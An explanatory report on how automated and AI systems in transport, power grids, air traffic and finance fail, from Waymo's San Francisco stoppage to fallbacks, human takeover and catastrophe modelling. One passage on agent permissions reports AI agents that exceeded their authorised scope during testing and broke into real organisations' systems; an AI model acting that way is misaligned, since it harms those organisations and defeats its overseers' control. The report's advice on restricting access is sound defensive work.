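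The day can be reconstructed from two filings with California's Public Utilities Commission. One is the account of the operator, Waymo (2026). The other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 pm | Some signals went dark, but Waymo saw no notable problems at first |
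| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reached the substation and had to move a Waymo that blocked the way |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo began recalling cars because some of its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal |
| 5:28 pm | City staff called Waymo's hotline about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | The city told Waymo to keep its cars away from a fire; 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold about a car blocking the road there |
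| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city received more reports of problems than at any other time that day |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A single car would therefore probably have passed a test that sent it through a few dark junctions. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to The Business Journal (2025).

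Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help, or about two per car. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA's claim that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled seems to confuse stops with cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The total also counts a two-minute stop the same as a 50-minute one, and Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

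The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a Waymo blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle waited 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures too low because staff were too busy to report everything, but it admits it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

### How requests for help pile up

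Suppose 10 remote staff each take 2 minutes to clear a request from a car, so together they can clear 300 an hour. On a normal day the cars send 100 requests an hour, and the staff are busy a third of the time. If a power cut raises the number to 600 an hour, requests arrive twice as fast as the staff can clear them.

| Time since the surge began | Requests received | Requests cleared | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car |
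|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 150 | 150 | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 600 | 300 | 300 | 60 minutes |

If requests then fall back to 100 an hour, the staff need another 90 minutes to clear the backlog. The company would have needed 20 people to keep up.

The cars can also make the surge worse, because a car that waits in a junction blocks others, which may then ask for help too. If each request leads to 0.5 more on average, 200 original requests an hour, which the staff could have handled, become 400, which they can't. The arithmetic is the same as in the branching model of power failures.

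Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. If all 70 helped San Francisco and each request took 2 minutes, they could handle 2,100 requests an hour. The 829 cars would exceed that limit if each asked for help more than about 2.5 times an hour, which seems plausible in a district where many traffic signals are out. The 2 minutes is an assumption that outsiders can't easily replace with real data. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven American operators the senator asked refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

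Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called Waymo's phone line for emergency services 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting effective help.

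Waymo took about 55 minutes from the start of the surge to suspend its service, and Koopman thought it should have acted sooner. In the invented example, 50 cars are waiting if the company suspends service after 10 minutes, and 275 if it suspends after 55. But suspending service doesn't clear the streets, because the cars still have to reach a depot or parking space through the same junctions without working traffic lights. A test should therefore continue until every car has reached one.

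It is less clear whether communications also failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks, whereas Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests. The cause matters because more staff won't help if messages arrive late. To tell the two causes apart, an operator needs to record when a car sent each request, when the request arrived, when someone opened it and when the answer reached the car.

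### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. It had introduced the confirmation rule when its fleet was smaller. Waymo also reported more training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

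The alert should help with the 55-minute delay. Marking an area shortens the queue but removes a human check when junctions are most chaotic. That check can also fail. The Markey report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. A test of the new setting should count wrong crossings as well as requests. Waymo described the changes but gave no test results.

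California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists a 30-second limit for responding to emergency crews. Operators also have two minutes after a message from local officials to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone. A company could send that instruction on time and still have a car in the zone, because a car stuck behind others can't leave. San Francisco had asked for more, including joint exercises, on the road where necessary, and emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows.

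### Later stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries.

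A commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the outage more specifically to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered an instruction to stop where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck for nearly two hours. This explanation is not an official finding. Baidu had not commented on the cause when The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new permits.

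The share of Baidu's Wuhan fleet that stopped is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times put the fleet in the hundreds, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* put it at more than 1,000. If only a tenth of the cars stopped, investigators could learn a lot from what those cars had in common, such as a server or a software version. Baidu resumed service in three districts in August, after about four months, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

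If the commentary is right, more remote staff would not have prevented the Wuhan stoppage. A Chinese national standard, whose drafters finished the text in June, would require a car to cope on its own when communications are unstable or remote help fails.

On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymos in San Francisco, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and needed towing. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also reported that cars without charge had blocked traffic. A long traffic jam can therefore drain the cars' batteries even without a power cut.

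On 18 November, Waymos blocked two flooded streets in the city, and the company suspended its service at around 11 am, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Five days later, it withdrew the cars at 4 am, before the next storm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Withdrawing the cars early was a clear improvement, but it depends on a forecast, and earthquakes come without one. After the power cut, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

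A tester can turn these events into failures to simulate:

| What fails | How to test it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Turn off all the lights in a district, then only half of them | Requests per hour, wrong crossings |
| Communications | Cut or delay the link for a second, a minute and an hour | Where the cars stop, how many restart by themselves |
| Remote staff | Remove half the staff, or make some answers late or wrong | Longest wait, unsafe advice that cars follow |
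| Depots and charging | Close the depots while the roads are full | Cars that run out of charge, time to clear the streets |

If four services can each work or fail, there are 15 combinations with at least one failure. Testers can reasonably start with combinations in which the failures share a cause, since a power cut can affect all four services.

### Why stopping works for one car but not for a fleet

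When a self-driving car can't continue safely, it usually pulls over or, if it can't, stops where it is. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition. This is often sensible for a single car on a city street, because a slower car does less harm in a collision and other drivers can go round a stopped one. But in 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over.

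Many cars are more likely to stop at once when a single failure can affect them all. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping in any hour. If they stop independently, an average of 0.8 cars will stop each hour, and 100 will practically never stop at once. But a lost cloud connection could stop 100 in the same minute. Years of data on isolated stops give almost no information about how likely such a mass stop is.

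Stopped cars can also trap each other. After the power cut, Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately. A remote assistant who sees only one car's cameras may tell it to proceed into a space that another car needs.

A useful test has to account for where each car stops, because three cars in front of a fire station can delay an ambulance or a fire engine, which is more serious than the nuisance of a hundred cars parked at the kerb.

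### Rescheduling trains

Trains can't steer round an obstacle, so a stopped train blocks the ones behind it. If trains run every five minutes, a 20-minute stop holds up four more. Stopping can also endanger the passengers. In 1995 a burning metro train stopped in a tunnel in Baku, Azerbaijan, and nearly 300 people died.

Lost communications can halt a railway even if it uses no AI. In October 2022 saboteurs cut cables at two places in Germany, which disabled the radio link between drivers and control centres. Trains across the north of the country stopped for about three hours. Many trains needed rescheduling that morning, but a rescheduling program would have had no reliable way to send its new plan to the drivers.

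AI4REALNET, the European project whose plans Mussi and colleagues described, tests train rescheduling in Flatland, an open-source simulator that represents the rail network as a grid. At each step the AI tells every train to continue, turn at a junction or stop. Trains break down at random and stand still for a while, so the AI has to hold or reroute the others. If it chooses badly, two trains can end up facing each other on a single track with no way past. The project covers both AI that reschedules trains by itself and AI that suggests options to a human dispatcher.

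The project's evaluation plan contains 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. Railways would need to see the results for each scenario separately, as with the weekly results in Grid2Op, in case the whole network locks up in one of them. The plan describes how to test the systems but contains no evidence that they pass.

The winner of the 2020 Flatland competition used conventional planning methods rather than a learned policy, and could plan routes for thousands of trains within minutes. An owner should therefore compare a learned system with a good conventional one, as with the power-grid controllers tested in Grid2Op. But breakdowns in Flatland normally affect trains independently, so a good score is weak evidence of how a system would perform in a power cut that stops every train in a region. A tester could simulate such a power cut by stopping all trains in one area at the same time step, hiding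 the positions of some and delaying the AI's commands to the rest.

### Advising air traffic controllers

An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait for help, and it can circle only while its fuel lasts. Suppose 20 aircraft are waiting to land, each with enough fuel to wait 45 minutes before it has to leave for another airport. If the airport can handle 30 landings an hour, all 20 land in time. If a failure halves that rate, only 11 land within 45 minutes and the other nine have to go elsewhere. Controllers should send some aircraft away early, while the other airports still have room.

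Aircraft in flight can't stop when a system fails, but other aircraft can be kept on the ground. Britain did this on 28 August 2023, when its system for processing flight plans received a plan containing two places with the same name. The software couldn't resolve the conflict and shut itself down to avoid giving controllers wrong data. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too. Controllers could still guide the aircraft already in the air, but they had to restrict new flights, which disrupted travel for more than 700,000 passengers. The system was conventional software, but an AI system with an identical backup would have the same weakness.

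For air traffic, AI4REALNET uses BlueSky, an open-source simulator from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. One AI assistant suggests how to divide the airspace among controllers, and another suggests changes to flight routes. Both leave the decision to a person, which limits the harm from a single bad suggestion. Controllers could still come to depend on them. If an assistant lets a controller handle 20 aircraft instead of 15 and then fails, the controller has five too many and can't pause them. A tester should therefore switch the assistant off at the busiest moment and see whether the controllers can still keep the aircraft apart.

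An AI assistant that advises air traffic controllers may be more dangerous when its data is old than when it has no data. In April 2025 controllers handling flights to Newark, near New York, lost radar and radio contact for up to about 90 seconds. In that time an aircraft flying at 250 knots covers more than six nautical miles, and the usual minimum distance between aircraft near an airport is about three. An assistant that kept calculating from the last known positions could recommend a route that was no longer safe. Testers can freeze the radar feed for 90 seconds and check whether the assistant withdraws its advice.

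## Setting limits, fallbacks and human takeover

Tests can show how an AI system fails, but its owner still has to plan for failures during operation. The plan covers what the AI may do and within what limits, what triggers the fallback, who takes over, and how the AI is put back into service.

### What the AI may do

Under the most cautious permission, the AI can only make suggestions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a control-room tool that offers grid staff several plans for relieving congested lines. The staff choose a plan and carry it out themselves. DB InfraGO, which runs Germany's rail network, is piloting an assistant for train dispatchers. Its recommendations currently appear beside the main control system and will later become part of it (Zieger and Richta, 2025, *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching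 Assistant ADA-PMB*). Integration should save dispatchers time, but the separate display also keeps the AI away from the controls. After integration, a software permission may be the only thing that does this, and someone could set it wrongly.

An owner should restrict what an AI agent can access, because telling it to stay within its task is not enough. In 2026 leading AI developers disclosed that, during testing and training, some of their agents had exceeded their authorised scope and broken into real organisations' computer systems. These agents weren't running infrastructure, but an owner should assume that an agent may try anything its access allows. An agent that reviews outage requests has to read them and add comments, but it doesn't need a password that can open a breaker, an unrestricted internet connection, or the right to change its own permissions and logs. The owner should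 have someone try to get past these restrictions before the agent starts work.

### Limits the AI can't change

An AI that acts alone needs limits that still hold when its calculations are wrong. The main protections differ in what they cost and how they usually fail:

| Protection | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on commands | Blocks some useful actions in an emergency | Every command is within its limit, but together they do harm |
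| Independent protection equipment | Separate sensors and hardware, regular testing | Disconnects something the grid still needs |
| Staged rollout | Months of delay, two versions to maintain | Early stages miss rare conditions |
| Rollback to an older version | Keeping the old version ready to run | The software is restored but the damage remains |
| Manual operation | Trained staff and regular practice | People are too slow or out of practice |

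Suppose an electricity company uses an AI to control 30 batteries, each of which can charge or discharge at up to 50 megawatts. The company limits the AI to 20 megawatts per battery in either direction, and to changing each battery's power by at most 5 megawatts a minute. The worst command can then swing a battery from charging at 20 megawatts to discharging at 20 over eight minutes. Without the limits, a battery could swing by 100 megawatts within seconds.

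But if the AI makes the same mistake with all 30 batteries, the total swing is 1,200 megawatts, even though each battery stays within its own limit. The company therefore needs a limit on the total too. It also has to accept that in an emergency the AI can't use 900 megawatts of the batteries' capacity unless a person releases it.

A fixed limit is cruder than a runtime shield but doesn't depend on predicting what an action will do. It should run on a local controller whose settings the AI can't change.

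Protection equipment goes further because it takes its own measurements of the grid. A relay disconnects an overloaded line whatever the AI has ordered. However, it protects only that line, not the whole grid. In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, a relay on the Sammis–Star line in Ohio disconnected the line because high current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. There was no short circuit, and the loss of the line started the wider cascade.

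### Trading halts and order-cancelling switches

Stock exchanges limit trading in a similar way. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close normally stops share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. These halts give people time to check the news and place orders to buy. In the flash crash of 2010, a five-second pause in futures trading was enough for prices to start recovering.

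The prospect of a halt can also make traders sell earlier than they planned. Suppose a fund plans to sell $50 million of shares over the afternoon, but the market has already fallen by 6%. A halt at 7% could leave it unable to sell, so it sells everything now. If other funds do the same, their selling pushes the market down to 7% and triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The best-known example is from China, where a new rule in January 2016 stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached the first threshold within 15 minutes of opening, and the second within minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. The economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing later built a model in which the prospect of a halt makes prices more volatile near the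 threshold and more likely to reach it.

In the US, by contrast, the market hit the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, and a working group set up by the exchanges found no significant magnet effect. The Chinese thresholds were lower and only two percentage points apart, so the effect probably depends on how the halts are designed. A firm that trains an AI to trade should include halts in its simulator and check whether the AI sells faster as a threshold approaches.

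Trading firms also have a switch that cancels all their open orders and blocks new ones. European rules have required one since 2018. The switch can't reverse completed trades. When Knight Capital's faulty orders stopped in 2012, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes the orders ran. At that rate, a four-minute search for a manager with the authority to use the switch would cost about $40 million.

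Cancelling orders with a kill switch can also create a risk. If a bank has just bought $100 million of bonds and the switch cancels the trade that would have hedged them, the bank is exposed to losses on the bonds until someone hedges them by hand. A program can trigger the switch at a preset loss, but a trader has to be ready to deal with any positions left unhedged.

### What triggers the fallback

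To decide when to switch to a fallback, the owner can monitor for old or missing data, inputs outside the training range, and a growing gap between forecasts and results. The AI's own confidence is a poor trigger, because a demand model trained only on mild summers may be just as confident in a heatwave. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine security agencies, recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.

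Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) points out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. Batteries might hold the grid at 50 hertz for an hour while a power station slowly fails, and then run empty. A monitor that checks only the frequency would give no warning, so it should also check how much power the batteries are supplying.

A sensitive trigger causes false alarms. If a monitor checks the AI every five minutes, it makes 105,120 checks a year. With one false alarm per 1,000 checks, the company would switch to the fallback unnecessarily about twice a week, and staff might start to ignore the trigger. Requiring two bad checks in a row would reduce this to about once in ten years if false alarms were independent. In practice, a false alarm often lasts for several checks, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting for the second check also leaves a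 faulty AI in control for five more minutes.

### Whether a person can act in time

Suppose an overloaded line will trip in 15 minutes. Staff need 5 minutes to detect the overload, 8 to diagnose it and 4 to get approval for a remedy. Approval comes at 17 minutes, two minutes after the line trips, and carrying out the remedy takes more time still.

| Change to the procedure | Minutes until staff may act | Minutes left before the trip |
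|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | −2 |
| AI detects the overload in 1 minute | 13 | 2 |
| Operator on duty may act without approval | 13 | 2 |
| Both of these | 9 | 6 |
| Automatic action reduces the overload, so the line trips after 30 minutes | 17 | 13 |

On a bad night, each step might take 20% longer. Faster detection alone would then fail, because 13 minutes would become 15.6. Removing the approval step alone would also fail, but the automatic action would still leave almost 10 minutes. It's often safer to automate a small, temporary action that gives people time to think than to hurry their decision. For failures that take only seconds, Bainbridge argued that the automatic response must be reliable, whatever it costs. If it can't be, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

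Grid operators ran out of time in this way during the 2003 blackout. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, at 3:35 pm the power company AEP asked for a 350-megawatt cut in power transfers to relieve an overloaded line in Ohio. Such cuts usually took 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, but the line tripped about six minutes after the request. It had touched an overgrown tree, so even a faster cut might not have saved it.

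### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge's paper explains why diagnosis may take longer than eight minutes. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators with the rest, including emergencies nobody knew how to automate. When operators have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal operation. But their skills have declined because they have spent their shifts watching a machine.

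They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out. If the diagnosis in the example took 15 minutes instead of 8, approval would come after 24 minutes.

Constant monitoring doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people can't watch a screen effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. It is also contradictory to ask a person to check an AI that the company installed because it makes better decisions than people. The person can at most judge whether a decision looks acceptable.

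As AI becomes more reliable, operators get even less practice at taking over. Suppose a system needs a human takeover twice a year and ten operators split the shifts equally, working one at a time. Each operator will handle a real takeover about once every five years, or once every ten if the system becomes twice as reliable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible.

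Her short paper argues from earlier research, mostly about industrial plants and aircraft, and it can't show how quickly a grid operator's skills fade. Her argument also doesn't imply that owners should remove people. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the variability in human behaviour that designers try to control is an indispensable asset. An operator who can depart from the procedure may be the only protection against an unforeseen failure.

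### How people use AI advice in experiments

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice in a simulated chemical plant. The study recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed the results of 87. One group had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. Another had the same tools and an AI that detected faults early and listed recovery steps.

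In the two easier scenarios, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster. The AI did not significantly improve the outcome in the hardest one, in which the reactor's cooling failed, alarms filled the screen, and participants had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes. With only 21 people in each of these groups, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result is discouraging for DB InfraGO, which hopes its assistant will be particularly helpful in stressful situations with many conflicts between trains.

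Simply prioritising the alarms reduced errors in the hardest scenario, but Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the groups with and without prioritised alarms, and one or two of these would probably look significant by chance.

Studies of medical images show that wrong advice can make people much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8%.

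*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a smaller effect in radiography. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. On those figures, advice improves average accuracy if it is right more than 26% of the time (4.8/18.2). As with demand forecasts, the yearly average could therefore be good even if the AI was wrong throughout a heatwave.

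Other evidence is more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing legal cases caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the gains from its good advice outweighed the losses from its bad advice, though checking a legal file is probably easier than diagnosing an overload in eight minutes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people under-rely on AI more often than they over-rely on it. Swissgrid's control room, for example, hardly used the Optimizer's recommendations.

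A human in the loop can therefore make a system safer, but the owner can't assume that it will. The owner should measure how many wrong recommendations staff accept and how many correct ones they reject. It's better to run this test on a simulator, because Bainbridge warned that operators lose trust if someone adds artificial failures to the real system. The simulated advice should also become less reliable as situations get harder, as it did in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a ship-navigation experiment.

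### The alarm failure in the 2003 blackout

People can follow bad advice, but they can also fail to act because the automation is silent. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* calls this an omission error. It happened in 2003 at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company whose alarm software stopped working without anyone in the control room noticing. The task force's report gives the sequence:

| Time on 14 August | What happened |
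|---|---|
| 2:14 pm | The last valid alarm arrived |
| 2:32 pm | AEP called about a line that had tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of it |
| 2:41 pm | The main alarm server failed, and its programs moved to a backup |
| 2:54 pm | The backup failed too |
| 3:05 pm | The first of three major lines tripped |
| 3:08 pm | Computer staff restarted the main server, but the alarms stayed frozen |
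| 3:32 and 3:41 pm | The second and third lines tripped |
| 3:42 pm | An operator told the computer staff that the alarms weren't working |

Operators ran the grid for 88 minutes without alarms. The rest of the system was still collecting mostly valid data, so the information they needed was available. But the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well, and discounted phone calls that suggested otherwise. Some paper charts drew flat lines because their data had stopped, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. The servers automatically paged the computer staff when they failed, but the staff didn't tell the control room.

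The blackout cut power to 50 million people. Operators "took no action" that might have contained it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The first lines went down because they had touched trees, but the alarm failure deprived operators of the chance to respond.

According to The Register (2004), a technology news site, a coding error in FirstEnergy's alarm software, which was not AI, let two processes change the same data at once and sent the program into an endless loop. FirstEnergy had nothing to warn operators that alarms had stopped arriving. An AI that filters alarms could also fail without operators noticing. The owner can guard against this by sending a test alarm every minute and having a separate device sound a warning if it doesn't arrive.

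### Keeping the fallback separate and in working order

FirstEnergy's backup failed because the alarm program was still frozen when it moved there. In Britain's 2023 air traffic failure, the backup had the same problem as the main system. A fallback should therefore not share the AI's data, cloud or supplier.

Suppose the AI fails on 1 day in 100 and so does the fallback. If the failures are unrelated, both fail on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. But if a tenth of the AI's failures come from a cloud service that the fallback also needs, the chance of both failing on a given day is

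0.01 × 0.1 + 0.009 × 0.01 = 0.00109

That is about once every 2.5 years. Making the fallback ten times as reliable would only extend this to about 2.7 years, so removing the shared cloud is much better. For the batteries, the fallback could be a fixed rule on each local controller, with its own frequency meter. This rule would earn less on ordinary days but would keep working if the AI, the cloud or the demand forecast failed.

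An unused fallback can also break without anyone noticing. If it breaks once every five years on average, and the owner tests it every *T* years and repairs it at once, it is out of order for roughly *T*/10 of the time. That's 10% with yearly tests and 0.8% with monthly tests. These figures assume that each test finds every fault, but checking only that the fallback starts can miss some. Staff should therefore disconnect the AI and its cloud on a quiet day and run the real service on the fallback for a whole shift, which also gives them practice.

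### Rolling out, rolling back and restoring service

Many failures follow a change, so owners should introduce a new version gradually. The battery company might first let the new version calculate commands without sending them, then let it control five batteries, then all 30. If the five batteries run for 30 days without a serious error, the company has 150 battery-days of evidence. By a common rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate is then 3 divided by 150, or 2% a day for each battery. With 30 batteries, that could still mean about four serious errors a week. A month-long trial of five batteries in spring also doesn't test how the new version handles a heatwave or what happens when all 30 batteries react together.

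Skipping the stages of a rollout can be disastrous, even with ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world without a staged rollout. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, disrupting airlines, banks, hospitals and other services. Staff had to repair many of the computers by hand because they couldn't start up to download a correction.

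Restoring an older version of an AI doesn't undo what the new one did. If the new version has emptied the batteries overnight, the old one starts the morning with no stored energy. The old version may also be unable to read a new data format, or a supplier may have withdrawn the model it depends on. The company should therefore practise the rollback before each rollout.

FirstEnergy's attempt to restore its alarms shows why staff should check with operators after a restart. Diagnostics after the 3:08 pm restart reported that every program was running, but the computer staff didn't ask the control room whether alarms were arriving. A complete restart would have fixed the problem, but staff decided against one that afternoon because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left operators with even fewer tools.

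An AI should have to meet a stricter standard to return to service than to stay in it. If the company takes the batteries away from the AI when its forecast error exceeds 5%, it might return them only after the AI has run for a day without controlling them and kept its error below 2%. With a single threshold of 5%, an AI whose error moved between 4.9% and 5.1% would repeatedly lose and regain control. The company should also return the batteries a few at a time, since all 30 changing their output at once could disturb the grid again.

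## Estimating losses with a catastrophe model, and where the method breaks down

Limits and fallbacks sometimes fail, so the owner of an AI system also needs to know how likely a failure is and how much it could cost. Insurers estimate the probability of large losses from hurricanes and earthquakes with a catastrophe model, which simulates possible events and the damage they would do to exposed assets.

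Before 1992, US insurers relied mostly on past claims to estimate catastrophe losses. One rule of thumb was to double the largest loss on record, which gave about $8 billion for a hurricane, according to The Actuary's *Insights* (2025). In August 1992 Hurricane Andrew cost nearly twice that, and almost a dozen insurers became insolvent. AIR Worldwide, a small modelling company, had estimated $13 billion within days of the storm. The final figure was $15.5 billion, according to a guide for US insurance regulators in NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary, Aug. 13, 2025, Minutes* (2025).

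### The parts of a catastrophe model

Companies divide their models up differently, but the calculation usually has four steps:

1. List the events that could happen, with the yearly probability of each and its intensity at every location, such as the wind speed. This list is the event set.
2. Record what the insurer covers at each location and what it is worth. This is the exposure.
3. Convert the intensity into damage, usually as a share of each building's value. Engineers call the relationship between the two a vulnerability curve.
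4. Apply the policy terms to find out how much of the damage the insurer pays for.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 buildings worth $500,000 each, 400 on the coast and 600 inland, and its event set contains only three storms. Each owner bears losses up to 2% of the building's value (the deductible), and the insurer pays at most 50% of the value (the limit).

| | Small storm | Medium storm | Severe storm |
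|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Damage on the coast, as a share of value | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| Damage inland, as a share of value | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Total damage | $13 million | $65 million | $180 million |
| Insurer pays | $6 million | $55 million | $154 million |

The insurer pays nothing inland in the small storm because the damage is below the deductible. In the severe storm, the limit reduces its payout on the coast by $16 million.

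To find the average annual loss, the modeller multiplies each payment by its probability and adds up the results. In millions of dollars:

(0.10 × 6) + (0.02 × 55) + (0.005 × 154) = 2.47

The insurer has to collect at least $2.47 million a year to cover its claims in the long run. It also needs enough money to survive a bad year, and for this it uses an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly probability that losses exceed each amount. If the storms are independent and each happens at most once a year, the curve has three steps:

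| Insurer's loss from the year's worst storm | Yearly probability of at least this loss | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 12.2% | 8 years |
| $55 million | 2.5% | 40 years |
| $154 million | 0.5% | 200 years |

The return period of a loss is 1 divided by its yearly probability. A 200-year loss can happen two years running, and it has a 14% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. People often misread the return period as a schedule.

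Insurers draw another curve for the total of all losses in a year. In this example, a small and a medium storm in the same year would cost $61 million together. The chance that the year's total exceeds $60 million is therefore 0.7%, compared with a 0.5% chance that a single storm's loss does.

The average damage isn't enough to work out the payments. Similar houses close together can suffer very different damage from the same wind, so models include a range around the average, as Oasis LMF explains in *Modelling methodology*. Suppose the small storm does 10% damage to one inland building in ten and none to the rest. The average is still 1%, but the damage to each affected building now exceeds the deductible, so the insurer pays $2.4 million inland instead of nothing.

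### What a full-scale model produces

Verisk, which now includes AIR Worldwide, simulates 100,000 years of natural disasters in more than 120 countries. Its *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) puts average insured property losses at $171 billion a year, with a 1% chance each year that they exceed $477 billion and a 0.4% chance that they exceed $606 billion. Actual losses over the past five years averaged $139 billion. This is consistent with the model, because a few terrible years raise the long-run average and a five-year period can easily contain none of them.

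Losses exceed $606 billion in about 400 of the 100,000 simulated years. That is enough for a precise calculation, but the simulated years aren't extra evidence. If Verisk has misjudged how often major hurricanes occur, the error affects every simulated year.

The results also change as modellers revise their work. In 2021 Verisk put the loss with a 0.4% yearly chance at $359 billion. Its estimate has risen by 69% in the five years since, while property values have grown by roughly 40%. Verisk attributes the rise in its estimate partly to new models, better data and changes in its view of the risk. NAIC notes that different models can give very different results for the same buildings, and that some insurers combine several. An owner should expect at least as much disagreement over AI failures, which people have studied for much less time.

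### How cyber models replace geography with shared technology

A storm damages buildings that are near each other. A cyberattack or an outage can affect companies on different continents because they use the same software or cloud service. Insurers call the build-up of exposures that a single event could hit together accumulation. To estimate it, cyber modellers keep the steps of a storm model but change what goes into them:

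| Part | Storm model | Cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A storm with a path and wind speeds | An attack or outage at a supplier |
| Who is affected | Owners of buildings in the storm's path | Companies that depend on the supplier |
| Exposure | Location and value of each building | Income, data and suppliers of each company |
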